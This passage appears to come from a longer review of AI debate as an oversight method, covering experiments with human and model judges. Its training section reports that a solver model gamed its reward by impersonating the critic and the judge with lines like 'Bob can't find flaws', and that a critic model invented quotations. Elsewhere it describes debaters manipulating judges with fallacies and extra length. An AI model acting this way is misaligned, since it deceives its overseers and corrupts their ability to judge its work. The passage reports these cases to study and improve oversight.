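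Judges outside a laboratory usually already have opinions about the question, and belief bias suggests that these will affect their verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the debates.

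| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

In both experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate and slightly less accurately after hearing a single adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, an adviser who argued against what mainstream judges already thought could talk them out of true beliefs, and their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

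The gain in the 2026 experiment is less impressive than it looks. The judges who read debates started almost nine points below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50 per cent. Guessing would not have helped the group with a single adviser, which started at about 50 per cent. Even with the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent, people still chose the wrong claim in more than two cases out of five.

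Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could draw further conclusions from what they had learned. For instance, some people read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then said whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debate did not cover the accident, but a judge convinced that supersonic airliners had existed could infer the answer. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent after it. This result is about as good as when the question matched the debate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

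Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than letting the judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Group discussion left accuracy essentially unchanged.

Model judges gained less from debate. When not told to hold a particular belief, most of the larger models already answered at least 85 per cent of the questions correctly before reading a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Newer models have since replaced the larger judges.

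Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in final accuracy from using seven model judges instead of three. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, likewise found that asking a model the same question repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. They also found that stronger model judges are less biased by an answer's position or length, but still show some bias.

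In all these experiments, the judges both learned new facts from the debaters and had to assess their reasoning. A judge who changes their mind about supersonic aircraft may have followed an argument or may simply have learned that Concorde existed.

### Fallacies and other tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, bears more directly on links between facts and conclusions. In it, 369 people each judged one of 68 dialogues about a detective story with a known culprit. Two model debaters accused different suspects. They could choose which facts to stress and how to interpret them but could not make any up, so judges mostly had to decide which suspect the facts pointed to.

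In 64 of the dialogues, one side's arguments were altered to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. That side might use fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or keep returning to the facts it had presented first. It accused the real culprit in half of these dialogues and an innocent suspect in the other half. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

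Liu and colleagues kept an altered dialogue only if, compared with the unaltered one, it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and moved none away. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for tricks that had already worked on a model, and the same tricks would probably have less effect in unselected dialogues. But the selected dialogues may be more relevant to AI debate, since training debaters to win also selects whatever works on the judge.

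The estimate for fallacies alone is 7.1 points, but its confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the study does not establish that fallacies help a debater. The estimates for the other alterations ranged from 7.2 to 11.1 points, with extra length the highest, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only about 75 people saw each kind of alteration.

Judges were not good at noticing the fallacies. Of the 76 people whose dialogue contained them, 54 per cent reported biased reasoning afterwards, but so did 49 per cent of those who read an unaltered dialogue. Across all four kinds of alteration, only 88 of 297 people (30 per cent) correctly identified the altered side. Those 88 chose that side less often than the others did (48 per cent against 63 per cent), but they were no better at finding the culprit. The altered side was right half the time, so a suspect may still be guilty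 even if the case against them rests on bad reasoning.

In *The Diamond Necklace*, one of the stories, judges had to decide who stole a necklace. One guest, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, and another, Colonel Barrow, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Neither fact was in dispute. Several judges reasoned that the pockets gave the colonel a good opportunity to hide the necklace, but the thief was Duncan. Among judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The pockets show only that the colonel could have taken the necklace, and judges had to see that this is weaker support than the marks.

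Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the same side spoke first in every dialogue about a given story, so the comparison is between one pair of stories and another, and the stories differed a good deal in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 29 per cent on one story and 72 per cent on another. Speaking first may well help, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the stories, which would require swapping the speaking order within each story.

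Even the unaltered dialogues gave little evidence that the truth has an advantage. Judges identified the culprit in 37 of 72 cases, about what guessing would produce. Six language models that judged the same four dialogues were right in 13 of 24 verdicts. Confidence was not a useful guide either, since people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Confidence was more useful in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall and 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Four detective stories are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and they may have favoured the wrong answer, since the innocent suspect was the one readers had found most suspicious.

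### Training a model against a judge

A model trained to please a judge can learn to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary method, a solver called Alice wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted and received the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

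Without Bob, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's rewards rose while her accuracy fell. She learned to write confident remarks as if they came from Bob and the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of the problems she got wrong shows how a judge can miss an unstated assumption. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed that afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after the secretary has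 typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the order, or may be absent, so the total is 704. Alice's solution included the comment that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob in the exchange, and the judge called her reasoning sound.

With Bob present, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed steady instead of declining. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers. This two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. The stability matters more, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

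In one successful debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. She derived a condition that any such numbers must satisfy, then assumed that every value satisfying the condition was possible. This mistake has the same form as concluding that Charles works with graphite because his hands are stained. Bob showed that the step failed by pointing out, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers gave her smallest value. The judge ruled against Alice, although Bob had not reconstructed her argument or stated her assumption as a premise.

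Bob also learned less helpful tactics. He complained about ambiguities in the problems' wording, and when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, although this also stopped him from explaining subtle errors properly. They think training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the protocol restricts them. Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment on easier problems, found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

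The judge seems to be a bigger obstacle than the critic. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They also had Alice write her reasoning as short numbered steps to make it easier to check without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with the ordinary method. Splitting a solution into steps apparently does not help much if the judge accepts bad steps.

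### Which facts a solution may leave unproved

Kenton and colleagues also told the judge that a solution may use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. A solution that relies on a more advanced theorem, lemma or paper must include a complete proof of that result, or the judge should count the solution as incorrect. The judge decides which results are advanced. Kenton and colleagues also warned the judge that Alice may cite results that do not exist.

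The rule limits a solution's unstated premises in advance to undergraduate-level facts. The judge does not have to work out which fact Alice had in mind, or whether she had any in mind, because any such fact that completes the step will do. Aristotle gives a similar reason why Doreius's supporter need not mention the crown, though his standard is what everybody in the audience knows. The rule also prevents a debater from rescuing a bad step with an impressive premise that the judge cannot check.

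A rule like this depends on people agreeing about what counts as background knowledge. Mathematicians have a fairly standard syllabus, but no syllabus covers whether a drug that is no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. In a debate about marijuana, a rule that allowed that premise without proof would assume the point in dispute, and a rule that required a complete proof of it would make the argument for legalization impossible to win.

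The rule can also conflict with the judge's main task of deciding whether Alice's final answer is correct. If she reaches the right number using an advanced theorem without proving it, the rule requires the judge to reject her solution even though the answer is correct. Bob did well by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped, although a skipped step does not show that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues also note that a judge who finds a real flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the answer happens to be right, which is much harder than finding the flaw.

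The rule would not have exposed the mistake about the letters, because Alice cited no theorem there. The false assumption was about when letter 9 arrived, so the judge could have caught it only by asking whether the stated facts allowed any other possibility.
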